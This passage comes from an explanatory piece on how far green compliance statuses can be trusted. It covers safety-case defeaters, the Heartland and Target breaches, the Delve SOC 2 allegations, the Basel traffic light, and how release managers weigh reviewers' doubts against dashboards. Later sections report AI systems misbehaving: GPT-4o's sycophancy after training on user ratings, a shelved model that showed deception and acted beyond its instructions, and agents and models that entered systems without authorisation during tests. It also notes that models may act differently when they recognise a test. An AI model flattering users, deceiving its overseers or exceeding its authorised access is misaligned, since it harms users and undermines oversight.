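No register of assumptions can be complete, so a company also needs protections that work even when it does not know which assumption is false. If CrowdStrike had first sent the July file to 1% of the affected computers, and had noticed the crashes and stopped, about 85,000 computers would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. If the interpreter had checked that the 21st input existed, it would have prevented the crashes.

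People can also search for unlisted assumptions by starting from the conclusion and asking how it could be wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby build this into a safety case by recording each doubt as a defeater. Engineers must refute each defeater or accept it as a residual risk before the case is finished. They keep refuted defeaters on record so later reviewers can see whether someone has already considered their doubts. Reviewers can go further and write a counter-case arguing that the system is unsafe.

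At CrowdStrike, a reviewer could have tried to disprove the claim that no file that passes the validator can crash the sensor. Looking for a counterexample would have given the reviewer a reason to compare the validator with the sensor, and they might have noticed that one used 21 inputs and the other 20. People who set out to confirm that the file was valid had no reason to make that comparison. This is hindsight, though, and the reviewer could have examined a different part of the sensor instead.

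For the invented company's claim that customers cannot obtain each other's data, a reviewer might raise three defeaters:

- *Unless two customers have the same phone number.* Engineers try this on a copy of the assistant, which asks for further proof of identity in every attempt. They record the result and treat the doubt as refuted.
- *Unless a customer asks in Polish, which nobody used when checking the grading program.* People regrade 50 Polish answers and find two disclosures that the program missed. The claim does not hold for Polish until the company fixes the problem.
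- *Unless a customer hands an unlocked phone to somebody else.* The company cannot fully prevent this, so a named manager accepts the risk for six months.

Accepting a doubt as a residual risk is sometimes reasonable, but it is also an easy way to dismiss an inconvenient doubt. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* works through an example with an unresolved defeater against the claim that monitoring detects all novel cyberattacks within a day. For illustration, it assumes the remaining doubt is minor and ignores it when weighing the evidence. That is fine in a demonstration, but a team with a release date could make the same assumption about a serious doubt. Practitioners using the method must decide for themselves how much confidence is enough, so the company should set that level before the reviewer starts.

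Poor records make such shortcuts harder to spot. Gohar and colleagues reviewed 46 papers and found that engineers document defeaters, or doubts about a safety argument, inconsistently. They warn that this could let people game an audit and project false confidence. For instance, a team might list 20 weak doubts and refute them all. They propose a standard card that records who raised a doubt and why, which assumptions lie behind it, how the team dealt with it, and what should reopen it. They have applied the card to two example systems but have not yet studied whether it helps its users.

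As with seeded faults, someone other than the check's author should raise the doubts. A company could use language models to generate more of them with little effort. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes several projects that used OpenAI's GPT models to identify defeaters. Somebody still has to separate the useful doubts from the rest, a task that *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) aims to automate. If the company uses the same model to raise doubts and to grade its tests, the model may miss the same problems in both tasks, much as CrowdStrike's validator and definitions file contained the same error.

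The company can roughly estimate how many assumptions are still missing by having two people search separately. Suppose one finds 30, the other finds 20, and 12 are on both lists. The second person found 12 of the first person's 30, or 40%. If that person also found 40% of all the assumptions, there are 20/0.4, or 50, in total. Together the two lists contain 38, so about 12 are missing. The true number is probably higher, because both people will tend to notice the obvious assumptions and overlook the obscure ones.

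Incidents will reveal some of the other assumptions. Leveson recommends asking why an assumption was missing from the list, because the reason may lead to more of them. If a customer obtains a relative's data through a shared account, the company should add shared accounts to the register. It may then find that nobody had thought of them because every test account has a single owner. Engineers can look for other ways in which test accounts differ from real ones, such as having no old orders, unpaid bills or previous complaints.

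## Judging another organisation's compliance status

A customer or regulator usually can't plant faults, read scripts or search for hidden assumptions, as an engineer inside the invented company can. They see a certificate, or a web page with a column of green ticks, and have to decide how far to rely on it.

Suppose a chain of shops wants to use the company's assistant and asks whether it is secure. The company sends back a certificate marked "compliant". That might mean that between January and March, an accounting firm chosen and paid by the company looked at evidence for 60 security controls on the system that stores customer accounts and found no failures. The company also selected the controls, which are rules or safeguards such as removing a former employee's access within a day.

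The long version is more useful because the shops can compare each part of it with what they need to know. The assistant gained access to addresses in May, after the period ended. The language model may lie outside the system that the accountants examined, in which case nobody tested whether prompts could make it reveal a stranger's order. If refund limits are not among the 60 controls, the accountants had no reason to look at them. The certificate could be entirely accurate but irrelevant to the risk the shops care about, like TD Bank's statement that it had "scenario based monitoring" of Zelle.

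A shared live dashboard is more up to date than a certificate, but the company being judged usually supplies the data and decides what triggers a red light.

### Heartland and Target

Visa, Mastercard and the other card networks require businesses that handle card payments to follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). Large businesses have an outside assessor check their compliance every year.

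Heartland Payment Systems processed card payments for American shops and restaurants. According to a federal indictment from August 2009, hackers broke into its corporate network on about 26 December 2007 and later stole more than 130 million card numbers. They got in through SQL injection, typing database commands into a web form meant for ordinary text. Heartland's chief executive, Robert Carr, later presented a timeline in which an assessor passed the company for the sixth year in a row on 30 April 2008. By then the attackers had been in the corporate network for four months, and they reached the payment network about two weeks later.

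Heartland struggled to find the intruders even when it was looking for them. In late October 2008, a card network warned it that banks suspected a breach at a payment processor. On 9 January 2009, outside investigators told Heartland they had found no problems, and within days the company learned it had been breached.

Target, the American retailer, passed its compliance assessment in September 2013. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a staff report based largely on press coverage and expert analyses, attackers were inside the company's network by 12 November. They had stolen a password from a refrigeration contractor that used Target's systems for billing and project management. By the end of November they had installed malware on most of Target's tills. They took about 40 million card numbers and the names and contact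 details of up to 70 million people.

The scope of the assessment mattered. Target told investors that the assessor had found "the portion of our network that handles payment card information" compliant, but the contractor's password apparently gave access to a billing system outside that portion. A former Target manager said the company rarely asked minor contractors for a second proof of identity when they logged in. The standard required a second proof for remote access to the payment network, but the attackers seem to have reached that network from inside Target's wider network.

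Target's security software detected the attack and raised urgent alerts on 30 November and 2 December, when the attackers began sending data out, but the security team did not act on them. Senate staff suggest that frequent false alarms may have led the team to dismiss the alerts. Target had reported $248 million in costs from the breach by the time the Congressional Research Service wrote *The Target and Other Financial Data Breaches*.

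### "They were not compliant when it happened"

Target and Heartland were not isolated cases. The trade magazine Digital Transactions described a growing list of retailers and processors that had passed an annual inspection and reported a breach less than a year later. But Visa's head of risk, Ellen Richey, said in March 2009 that investigators had never found a breached company to be compliant at the time of its breach. Visa took Heartland off its list of compliant processors that month and put it back a few weeks later, after a new assessment.

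According to Target's later filings with the US financial regulator, an investigator working for the card networks alleged that it, too, had not been compliant when the attackers struck, despite the assessment that autumn. Money was at stake because the networks wanted Target to cover fraud losses. Target maintained that it would owe them only if it had broken the standard in a way that contributed to the breach.

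A company that passed its assessment may well have been non-compliant when it was attacked. It could pass in September and let a safeguard lapse in October, much as Equifax's traffic inspection stopped when a certificate expired. "Compliant" can then mean either that an assessor passed the company or that it met every requirement on the day of the attack. Customers can see only the first, and an investigator normally examines the second only after something has gone wrong.

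The second meaning is very hard to meet. If a standard has 200 requirements, and a company meets each one 99% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that it meets all 200 on a given day is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. About 87% of such companies would be in breach on any given day, including those that nobody attacks. An investigator who has three months and full access after an attack will therefore nearly always find a violation, but finding one is almost no evidence of why the attack succeeded.

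Testing the reply requires examining companies that have not been breached as closely as those that have. Verizon, which both assesses companies and investigates breaches, came fairly close to doing this in its *2017 Payment Security Report*. None of the breached companies it had investigated was fully compliant at the time. Among the companies it assessed in 2016, about 55% were fully compliant at an interim check and about 45% were not. If the two groups were comparable, non-compliance would be about 2.2 times as common among the breached companies (100% against 45%), which would be evidence that the standard helps. They probably aren't comparable, because investigators look harder after a breach, and companies that hire an assessor may be more careful than those that call in investigators.

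Some violations also matter more than others, and here Target's legal position was sensible. An investigator should have to name the requirement that failed and explain how meeting it would have hindered the attack. The malware at Target copied unencrypted card data from the tills' memory. A 2014 article reposted on the mailing list BreachExchange quotes Troy Leach, technology chief of the council that maintains PCI DSS, saying that the standard did not require encryption at the till or within a shop's own network. Target could therefore have met the encryption rules in full and still exposed the data. The standard did require monitoring of critical system files, though. The Senate staff point out that Target could have met this requirement by allowing only approved programs to run, which might have stopped the malware.

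The reply makes the standard impossible to refute when nobody reports how often unbreached companies fail the same inspection. It is also an odd defence to offer a customer, who would have wanted Target's September certificate as evidence that the company was compliant in November. The certificate was poor evidence of that if Target stopped being compliant within about ten weeks of its assessment, or if the assessor missed a violation.

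A breach doesn't prove that the company was careless. In December 2009 a federal judge in New Jersey dismissed a lawsuit by Heartland's shareholders, partly because a company can put a lot of emphasis on security and still be broken into.

### SOC 2 and the allegations against Delve

Software companies that sell to other businesses often need a SOC 2 report, and having one can decide who wins a contract, according to Inc. For the report, a licensed accounting firm examines a company's controls against criteria published by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The examination always covers security, and the company can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of its processing.

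There are two types of SOC 2 report. A Type I report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on one date, and a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, often between three and twelve months. In both, the company describes its system and lists its controls, and the accountants write the overall opinion. In a Type II report, the accountants also design the tests and record the result of each. A reader who sees only a SOC 2 badge on a website can't tell which type it refers to or what the accountants found, which may include failed tests.

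Delve, a start-up founded in 2023, sells software that is supposed to get companies through this process in days. In March 2026 a pseudonymous author who claimed to be a customer accused it of faking much of the work (DeepDelver, 2026, *Delve*). The author alleged that the company gave customers minutes of board meetings that never took place, wrote the auditors' conclusions, and relied on audit firms that signed whatever they received. Delve denies all of this.

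Much of the case rests on a leaked collection of draft reports, 494 of them for SOC 2. DeepDelver found the same stock sentence about security software in 493 of those. All 259 Type II drafts reportedly had the same test results, down to the same word missing from a sentence about security incidents. Every one recorded that the auditor could not test how the company announces significant staffing changes, because there had been none. Even if each company had a 99% chance of having no such change during its audit period, the chance that all 259 had none would be about 7%. For growing start-ups, 99% is far too high an estimate.

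Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* argues that overlap is normal because most companies in this business let customers adopt a fixed set of controls. It describes the pre-filled minutes and forms as templates that customers were responsible for correcting. It adds that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final report. A later statement, reposted by Infinity Compliance, insists that Delve has never signed a final report.

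The first part of this answer explains why the lists of controls look alike, but not why the test results are identical. The second part might explain that, because the leaked documents were drafts and Delve says the auditors' testing comes after the draft. The results may have been placeholder text that the auditors later replaced. DeepDelver alleges that auditors signed the template unchanged. Comparing the signed reports with the drafts and asking the auditors for their working papers could settle much of this.

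For anyone reading a shared dashboard, the most relevant allegation concerns Delve's trust pages, where its customers publicly list their security measures. DeepDelver alleges that a customer could publish a full page before doing any work, and that the page listed a data recovery rehearsal that never happened. Oliver, in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, relays a further claim that 321 of 322 such pages listed identical controls. If so, a prospective customer would have learned nothing by comparing two companies' pages.

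Delve's founders called the posts a coordinated smear campaign based on fabricated claims and data taken out of context. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reported on 9 April that Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed Delve, had removed the company from its directory. One founder described this as "parting ways". Delve offered customers free repeat audits and promised a new network of auditors, according to another article reposted by Infinity Compliance. A repeat audit would be more convincing if the customer found the audit firm itself.

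Customers who relied on these reports can't just wait for the outcome. The security advisory firm IANS warns in *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) that if a certification turns out to be flawed, the companies that relied on it may be liable.

### The Basel traffic light

Banking regulators have a green status whose exact meaning anyone can work out. Since the 1990s, they have let large banks use their own models to estimate value at risk, the measure of possible daily losses behind JPMorgan's limits in 2012. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, published a test for these models in 1996. The bank compares its estimate with the actual result on each of 250 trading days, about a year, and counts an exception whenever it loses more than the estimate. The estimate is meant to cover losses on 99% of days, so a correct model should average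 2.5 exceptions a year.

Up to four exceptions put the model in the green zone, five to nine in the yellow, and ten or more in the red. In the original rules, the bank's capital requirement was at least three times its value at risk, and the multiplier rose through the yellow zone and reached four in the red zone.

If a model underestimates risk so that its true exception rate is 2%, and the days are independent, the chance of exactly *k* exceptions is C(250, *k*) × 0.02^*k* × 0.98^(250−*k*), where C(250, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* days out of 250. For zero to four exceptions this gives 0.6%, 3.3%, 8.3%, 14.0% and 17.7%. Adding these up, a model with twice as many exceptions as it should have still gets a green light in 43.9% of years.

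| True exception rate | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (correct) | 89% | 11% | under 0.1% |
| 2% | 44% | 53% | 3% |
| 3% | 13% | 65% | 22% |

A model with a 2% rate is about half as likely to have a green year as a model with a 1% rate (0.44/0.89, a likelihood ratio of about 0.49). If a regulator thought the two rates were equally likely, a green year should lower the chance of the worse rate from 50% to 33%. That is useful evidence, but it isn't enough to call the model validated.

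The Committee knew this and published the probabilities along with the rule. A stricter limit would have penalised more banks with correct models, and 250 days of data is too little to reliably tell correct models from incorrect ones. With 1,000 days and a limit of 14 exceptions, a correct model would pass about 92% of the time and the 2% model only about 10%. But four years of data would include trades and markets that no longer resemble the current ones.

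Before the financial crisis, banks' status was green for a different reason. *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?* (Christophe Pérignon, Zi Yin Deng and Zhi Jun Wang, 2008) examined the six largest Canadian banks and found two exceptions in 7,354 trading days, when correct models would have had about 74. These models were far too cautious, so a large deterioration could have gone unnoticed. If the exception rate had risen more than thirtyfold, to 1%, each bank would still have had an 89% chance of a green year.

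After the markets changed, Deutsche Bank reported 12 exceptions in 2007 and 35 in 2008. UBS reported 29 in 2007 and 50 in 2008, or about one trading day in five that year. James O'Brien and Paweł Szerszeń of the Federal Reserve found the same pattern at large American banks, whose estimates were very cautious before the crisis but produced too many exceptions, bunched together, during it.

Ten exceptions are enough for red, so the traffic light did eventually work at Deutsche Bank and UBS, but slowly. If a model's exception rate jumps from almost nothing to 10%, the fifth exception arrives after about 50 trading days, or ten weeks, when the losses have already happened. The count also ignores the size of each loss, so a bank whose losses exceed its estimate by a dollar on five days gets a yellow light, while one whose losses exceed it by a billion dollars on four days stays green.

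### Whether compliance reduces failures

The cases of Heartland, Target and a few banks can't show that compliance is worthless, and neither could a longer list.

Suppose 95% of payment processors hold a certificate because the card networks require it. If certification had no effect on the risk of a breach, about 95% of breached processors would be certified. If it halved the risk, the figure would still be about 90%. Either way, a journalist could list many certified companies that were breached. To tell whether certification helps, you need to compare the breach rates of certified and uncertified companies.

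The British government reports that organisations using the controls in its Cyber Essentials scheme make 92% fewer insurance claims. The controls may explain some of that gap, but organisations that get certified were probably more careful to begin with, and the raw comparison can't separate the two effects.

In *Adverse selection in online "trust" certifications*, Benjamin Edelman (2011) found that websites with a privacy seal from TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as websites without one. Dubious sites had more to gain from the seal, and TRUSTe did not keep them out, so this result could arise even if the seal made no site less trustworthy.

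Better studies follow the same organisations over time. Kala Viswanathan, Matthew Johnson and Michael Toffel did this for OHSAS 18001, a workplace safety standard, using American injury records. Workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries than others, and certification then led to a further drop of about 20%. Results for hospitals were more mixed. In *Meaningful Healthcare Security* (2018), Juhee Kwon and Eric Johnson studied hospitals that formally declared they had met a federal standard for electronic records, which included security requirements. Breaches by outsiders fell at first but did not keep falling the next year, while accidental breaches by staff rose before they fell.

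The firmest evidence comes from two experiments, both of which concern checking more than certification. California's workplace regulator chooses some of its inspections at random. David Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Relative to the others, injuries at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4% and the cost of injuries fell by 26%.

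The other experiment concerns who pays the auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, found that these auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements, and later paid bonuses for accuracy. Auditors became about 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories then polluted less. Because the researchers tested these changes as a package, the study can't show which mattered most.

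None of these studies involved AI systems, and language models differ from factory chimneys in many ways. For example, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Still, I think it would be too generous to credit the certificate itself on this evidence.

 

Together, the results suggest that compliance checks can reduce harm, and that much of the benefit depends on whether the checker has a reason to report bad news.

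### What to ask the holder of a green status

A customer can put most of these questions in an email. An auditor or regulator can insist on seeing the evidence behind the answers.

1. **Which systems and features does the status cover, and what did you leave out?** For an AI product, ask specifically whether anyone tested the model's behaviour or only the computers it runs on.
2. **When did the period end, and what has changed since?** A new tool, model or group of users may fall outside the assessment.
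3. **Who chose the controls, designed the tests and wrote the conclusions?** In a SOC 2 engagement, the last two jobs belong to the auditor. An auditor who receives finished conclusions from a software platform should discard them and start again.
4. **Who chose and paid the assessor?** The usual answer is the company itself, which doesn't make the result false. A regulator can do what the researchers did in Gujarat and assign the assessors.
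5. **Which tests failed, and which could the assessor not carry out?** Ask for the full report, since a badge won't show either.
6. **What result would have turned this light red, and when did that last happen?** If the company can't name one, the green light is not evidence.
7. **How often would a bad system get the same green light?** Few companies will have a figure as exact as the Basel Committee's, but one that plants faults in its own checks can give an estimate.
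8. **Can we pick some controls and see the original evidence?** If half of a company's 100 controls exist only on paper, five random picks have a 97% chance of including at least one of them. If only ten are fictitious, the chance is 42%, and ten picks raise it to 67%.
9. **Who will tell us if the status lapses, and how soon?** A customer can write a deadline into the contract, so that it doesn't have to wait for the next annual report.

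A company may have good reason to withhold some of the evidence, because a detailed list of its weaknesses would help an attacker. It can offer to show the evidence under a confidentiality agreement or to an expert the customer picks. If it refuses that too, the customer should decide as if the certificate did not exist.

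## Deciding when judgement and the dashboard disagree

A release manager who distrusts a green dashboard has to decide whether to hold the update. The distrust often starts with a colleague who feels that something is wrong but can't say what. OpenAI faced this choice in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and later published an unusually frank account of how it decided.

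### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company checked a new version of its model before launch. It ran automated evaluations of mathematics, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness. Safety evaluations, which could block the launch, dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, and OpenAI also tested answers about subjects such as suicide and health. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and tracked their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences and usage. Experienced staff also talked to the model, in sessions the company calls "vibe checks", to catch what the other checks might miss.

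The automated evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly raised sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. No check in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage it and the company's researchers were studying related problems.

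OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

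The users' approval was weaker evidence than it looked. Among other changes, the update added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the A/B test then counted the same kind of ratings. A model trained to earn a thumbs-up can do so by being more useful or more flattering, and the ratings alone can't show which. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

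Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before a release. Researchers make their living by improving scores, so they tend to trust what they can measure over a gut feeling. But Lambert says that models often seem odd and that it is very hard to work out what is wrong with them. If testers had felt uneasy about every earlier update, and those updates had turned out fine, their unease would have been weak evidence of a problem. OpenAI gives no figures on how often that happened. It had released only five major updates in the year since GPT-4o's launch, so there was hardly any track record to judge the testers by.

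### What became of the promise

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat deception, hallucination, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. Until then, it had used its tests for deception and hallucination mostly to track progress. It also committed to block launches based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B tests look good.

OpenAI seems to have kept the part of its 2025 promise about deception. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model before OpenAI's staff start using it, which is earlier than the promise required. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, also lists alignment testing as part of internal deployment.

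In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model it had planned to release in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked it to do without checking with them. In *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), Jain explains that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. A dashboard that counted completed tasks could well have shown this persistence as an improvement.

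Abandoning a release weeks before its date is expensive, so the decision is good evidence that a gate can stop a release. The gate may have been easier to enforce that week than in a quieter one, though. OpenAI had just paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorisation, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day.

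The decision doesn't test the harder half of the promise, because GPT-6.1 Astra did badly on alignment tests and the measurements therefore supported the researchers' concerns. In April 2025 the two conflicted. OpenAI does not appear to have published a case in which testers' doubts alone stopped a launch that looked good on every metric. Such cases may exist, since a company has little reason to announce that it delayed a minor update over testers' doubts.

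### The case for trusting the rule

A large body of research suggests that OpenAI was right to be wary of its testers' feelings. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared the predictions of experts who studied a case with those of a fixed formula that used a few facts about it. They predicted things such as whether a prisoner would reoffend or a student would pass a course. The formula did at least as well as the experts in all but one study.

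William Grove and colleagues repeated the comparison across 136 studies in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000). Formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. They were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while experts were substantially better in only 6% to 16%. This pattern held regardless of the experts' experience.

Formulas do well partly because they always give the same answer for the same file, whereas an expert who sees it on Monday and again on Friday may reach different conclusions. A formula fitted to past cases also weights each fact by how well it has predicted the outcome, while people are easily swayed by a vivid detail.

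Grove and colleagues found that experts did relatively worse when they had information from an interview. That is a problem for anyone who relies on vibe checks, because a tester who chats with a model for an hour is doing something similar. Anthropic's survey of its own staff also showed that judgement doesn't always err on the side of caution.

The research applies best to repeated cases with known outcomes. Suppose the invented company has records of 20,000 past refunds and knows which were fraudulent. A formula fitted to those records will probably spot fraud better than an employee who reviews each request, so the employee should rarely overrule it. The same applies to someone who wants to overrule a failed account-access test because the seven disclosures "don't look serious".

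GPT-4o's sycophancy was a different kind of problem from those in Meehl's and Grove's studies, which compared how well people and formulas predicted the same thing. OpenAI's scores measured mathematics, usefulness and popularity, and none covered what the testers had noticed. The scores could have been more accurate than the testers on everything they measured and still not have helped detect the sycophancy.

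Meehl recognised that judgement should sometimes overrule a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and you then learn that the professor has just broken a leg. You should ignore the formula, because it was never fitted to people with broken legs. Meehl also warned that experts see such exceptions far too often. A reviewer who wants to overrule a check should therefore be able to name the fact that the check leaves out.

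Companies can also use a fixed rule to combine people's doubts, because people are bad at weighing such evidence themselves. Suppose five testers each try the new version separately, and the company holds the update if at least two of them object. If each tester objects to 40% of defective updates and 10% of sound ones, the rule will hold about 66% of defective updates and 8% of sound ones. It catches more defects than any single tester and raises fewer false alarms. The gain will be smaller if the testers talk to each other first or all have the same blind spots.

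### Risks with no outcomes to learn from

Anthropic regularly rates the risk that its models will cause catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' intentions. No such catastrophe has ever happened, so nobody can fit a formula to past cases. Anthropic (2026) rated this risk "very low" in the system card for Claude Mythos 5, although the card's summary mistakenly listed it as "low" until the company corrected it on 25 June.

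Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that on 30 July the company reported three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were taking cybersecurity tests with their safeguards deliberately switched off, and a mistake in an outside firm's test environment had given them internet access. On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests, in which the testers had intentionally given the model internet access.

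Anthropic then raised its risk rating. In its September system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, it puts the risk at "low rather than very low" and attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents. The rating rose even though, according to the same card, Mythos 5.1 did better than Mythos 5 on the automated audit of misaligned behaviour, one of Anthropic's main automated measures.

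Greater uncertainty about a safety argument can raise the risk even if the argument is probably right. The change can therefore make sense even though Anthropic's August risk report, quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, says that its arguments "likely still support" the old rating. Suppose, with invented figures, that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 100,000 if a company's safety argument is sound and 1 in 100 if it isn't. If the company is 99% sure of the argument, the overall chance is 0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about 1 in 9,100. If incidents reduce its confidence to 95%, the overall chance rises to about 1 in 2,000, which is more than four times as high.

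Anthropic deserves credit for giving incidents more weight than its own reassuring argument. The practical effect is harder to see, because it released Fable 5.1 to the public with the worse rating. Axios reported in August 2026 that the company had no plan to release an apparently more powerful internal model, but was not slowing development broadly (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*). A rating would be more useful if the company said in advance what it would do differently at each level.

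### What it costs to act on a doubt

For ordinary updates, a company can estimate whether a reviewer's doubt is worth a delay. Suppose 1,000 of the invented company's updates pass all their checks, but 50 of them (5%) still have a serious defect. A reviewer doubts 60% of the defective updates and 10% of the sound ones. That makes 30 justified doubts and 95 false alarms, so an update the reviewer doubts has a 24% chance (30/125) of being defective.

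Suppose that holding an update for a week to investigate costs $20,000, that the investigation finds 80% of serious defects, and that releasing a defective update costs $400,000. Investigating all 125 doubts costs $2.5 million and stops 24 defective updates, which saves $9.6 million. The company saves a net $7.1 million even though three quarters of the doubts were false alarms.

The table shows the results for less perceptive reviewers:

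| Share of defective updates doubted | Share of sound updates doubted | Doubts per 1,000 updates | Justified doubts | Net result of acting on every doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 125 | 30 | $7.1 million gain |
| 40% | 30% | 305 | 20 | $0.3 million gain |
| 20% | 20% | 200 | 10 | $0.8 million loss |

The reviewer in the last row doubts sound and defective updates equally often, so the doubts give no information about which updates are defective, and the delays are wasted. The reviewer in the middle row is not much better but still roughly breaks even.

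More generally, a delay is worth its cost if the chance of a defect exceeds D/(qL), where D is the cost of the delay, q is the chance that the investigation finds a defect if there is one, and L is the loss from releasing a defect. In this example, the threshold is 20,000/(0.8 × 400,000), or 6.25%. An update that nobody doubts has a lower chance of a defect than this, so the company should release it on time.

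Whether to act on a reviewer's doubts depends heavily on the stakes. If a defect would cost only $40,000, perhaps because it makes the assistant long-winded, acting on the best reviewer's doubts would lose about $1.5 million. Delay can also be dangerous. If an update repairs a security hole and each week without it costs $100,000, the break-even chance of a defect rises to about 31%, and the same doubt no longer justifies waiting.

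A manager who sees these doubts one at a time will probably undervalue them. With 52 updates a year, the best reviewer would raise six or seven doubts, and only one or two would be justified. The chance of a year with no justified doubts is about one in five. After such a year, the reviewer would have a reputation for raising false alarms, even though acting on the doubts saves the company money in the long run.

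### A procedure for disagreements

To guard against automation bias, the company should collect reviewers' doubts before anyone sees the scores. Each reviewer spends an hour with the new version, then writes down whether they would release it, how sure they are, and which conversations bothered them. Reviewers can write "It feels off" as long as they attach examples.

A serious doubt then delays the update for a fixed time, such as two working days, while someone tries to turn the doubt into a test. OpenAI's testers could have written 200 messages in which a user describes a bad plan, and sent them to the old and new versions. If the old version had endorsed 20 of the plans and the new one 60, the company would have measured the problem before launch. If both had endorsed 20, the testers would have had to look for another explanation or release the update.

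Someone also needs the power to stop a release without asking permission. The company should name this person and a deputy, and neither should have a target for shipping on time. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which covers severe risks, gives its internal safety group less power, because OpenAI's leadership can reject the group's recommendations. A committee of the board oversees leadership's decisions.

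Even a strong internal veto lasts only as long as the company's leaders respect it. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) gives OpenAI credit for holding the model back, but argues that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. This objection matters little for an assistant that issues small refunds, but much more for a model that could harm people who never agreed to use it, since they bear part of the risk and have no say in the decision.

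Anyone who overrides the dashboard or a reviewer's judgement should have to give a written reason that answers the specific objection. OpenAI's reason for releasing the GPT-4o update, that users liked it, would not have been enough under this rule, because people can like a model that flatters them. A reviewer who stops an update should write down what evidence would change their mind, so that the hold doesn't last indefinitely.

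Written reasons are easier to judge against a written safety argument. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any advanced reinforcement learning run. If such a document claims that a model stays within its instructions, someone who doubts this can point to the claim and explain what is wrong with it.

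The rules should be stricter for overriding a failed check than for overriding a pass. One reviewer's doubt can hold an update whose checks all passed, because an unnecessary delay costs $20,000 and a defective release costs $400,000. Releasing an update that failed a check should require evidence that the check was wrong, confirmed by somebody outside the release team. Research on prediction supports this caution, and so does a study of hiring decisions. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) examined 15 firms that had started testing job applicants. Managers who more often hired against the test's recommendations ended up with workers who left sooner.

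Twice a year, someone outside the release team should go through every disagreement and record how it turned out. The company will eventually learn whether a doubt was justified if it released the update anyway, but not if it held the update back, so a reviewer whose doubt stopped a release may look overcautious. Engineers can reduce this imbalance by finishing their investigations of abandoned updates, even though the results will no longer affect the release decision.

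The company will need a long time to establish from its reviews that doubts are worthless. If it has overruled eight doubts and none of those updates caused trouble, the true share of justified doubts could still be as high as 31%, at 95% confidence, far above the 6.25% that makes a delay worthwhile. To show that the share is below 6.25%, the company would have to overrule about 47 doubts in a row without an incident, which would take about seven years at the best reviewer's rate. It can learn much sooner by occasionally giving its reviewers a copy of the assistant with a planted defect and seeing who objects.
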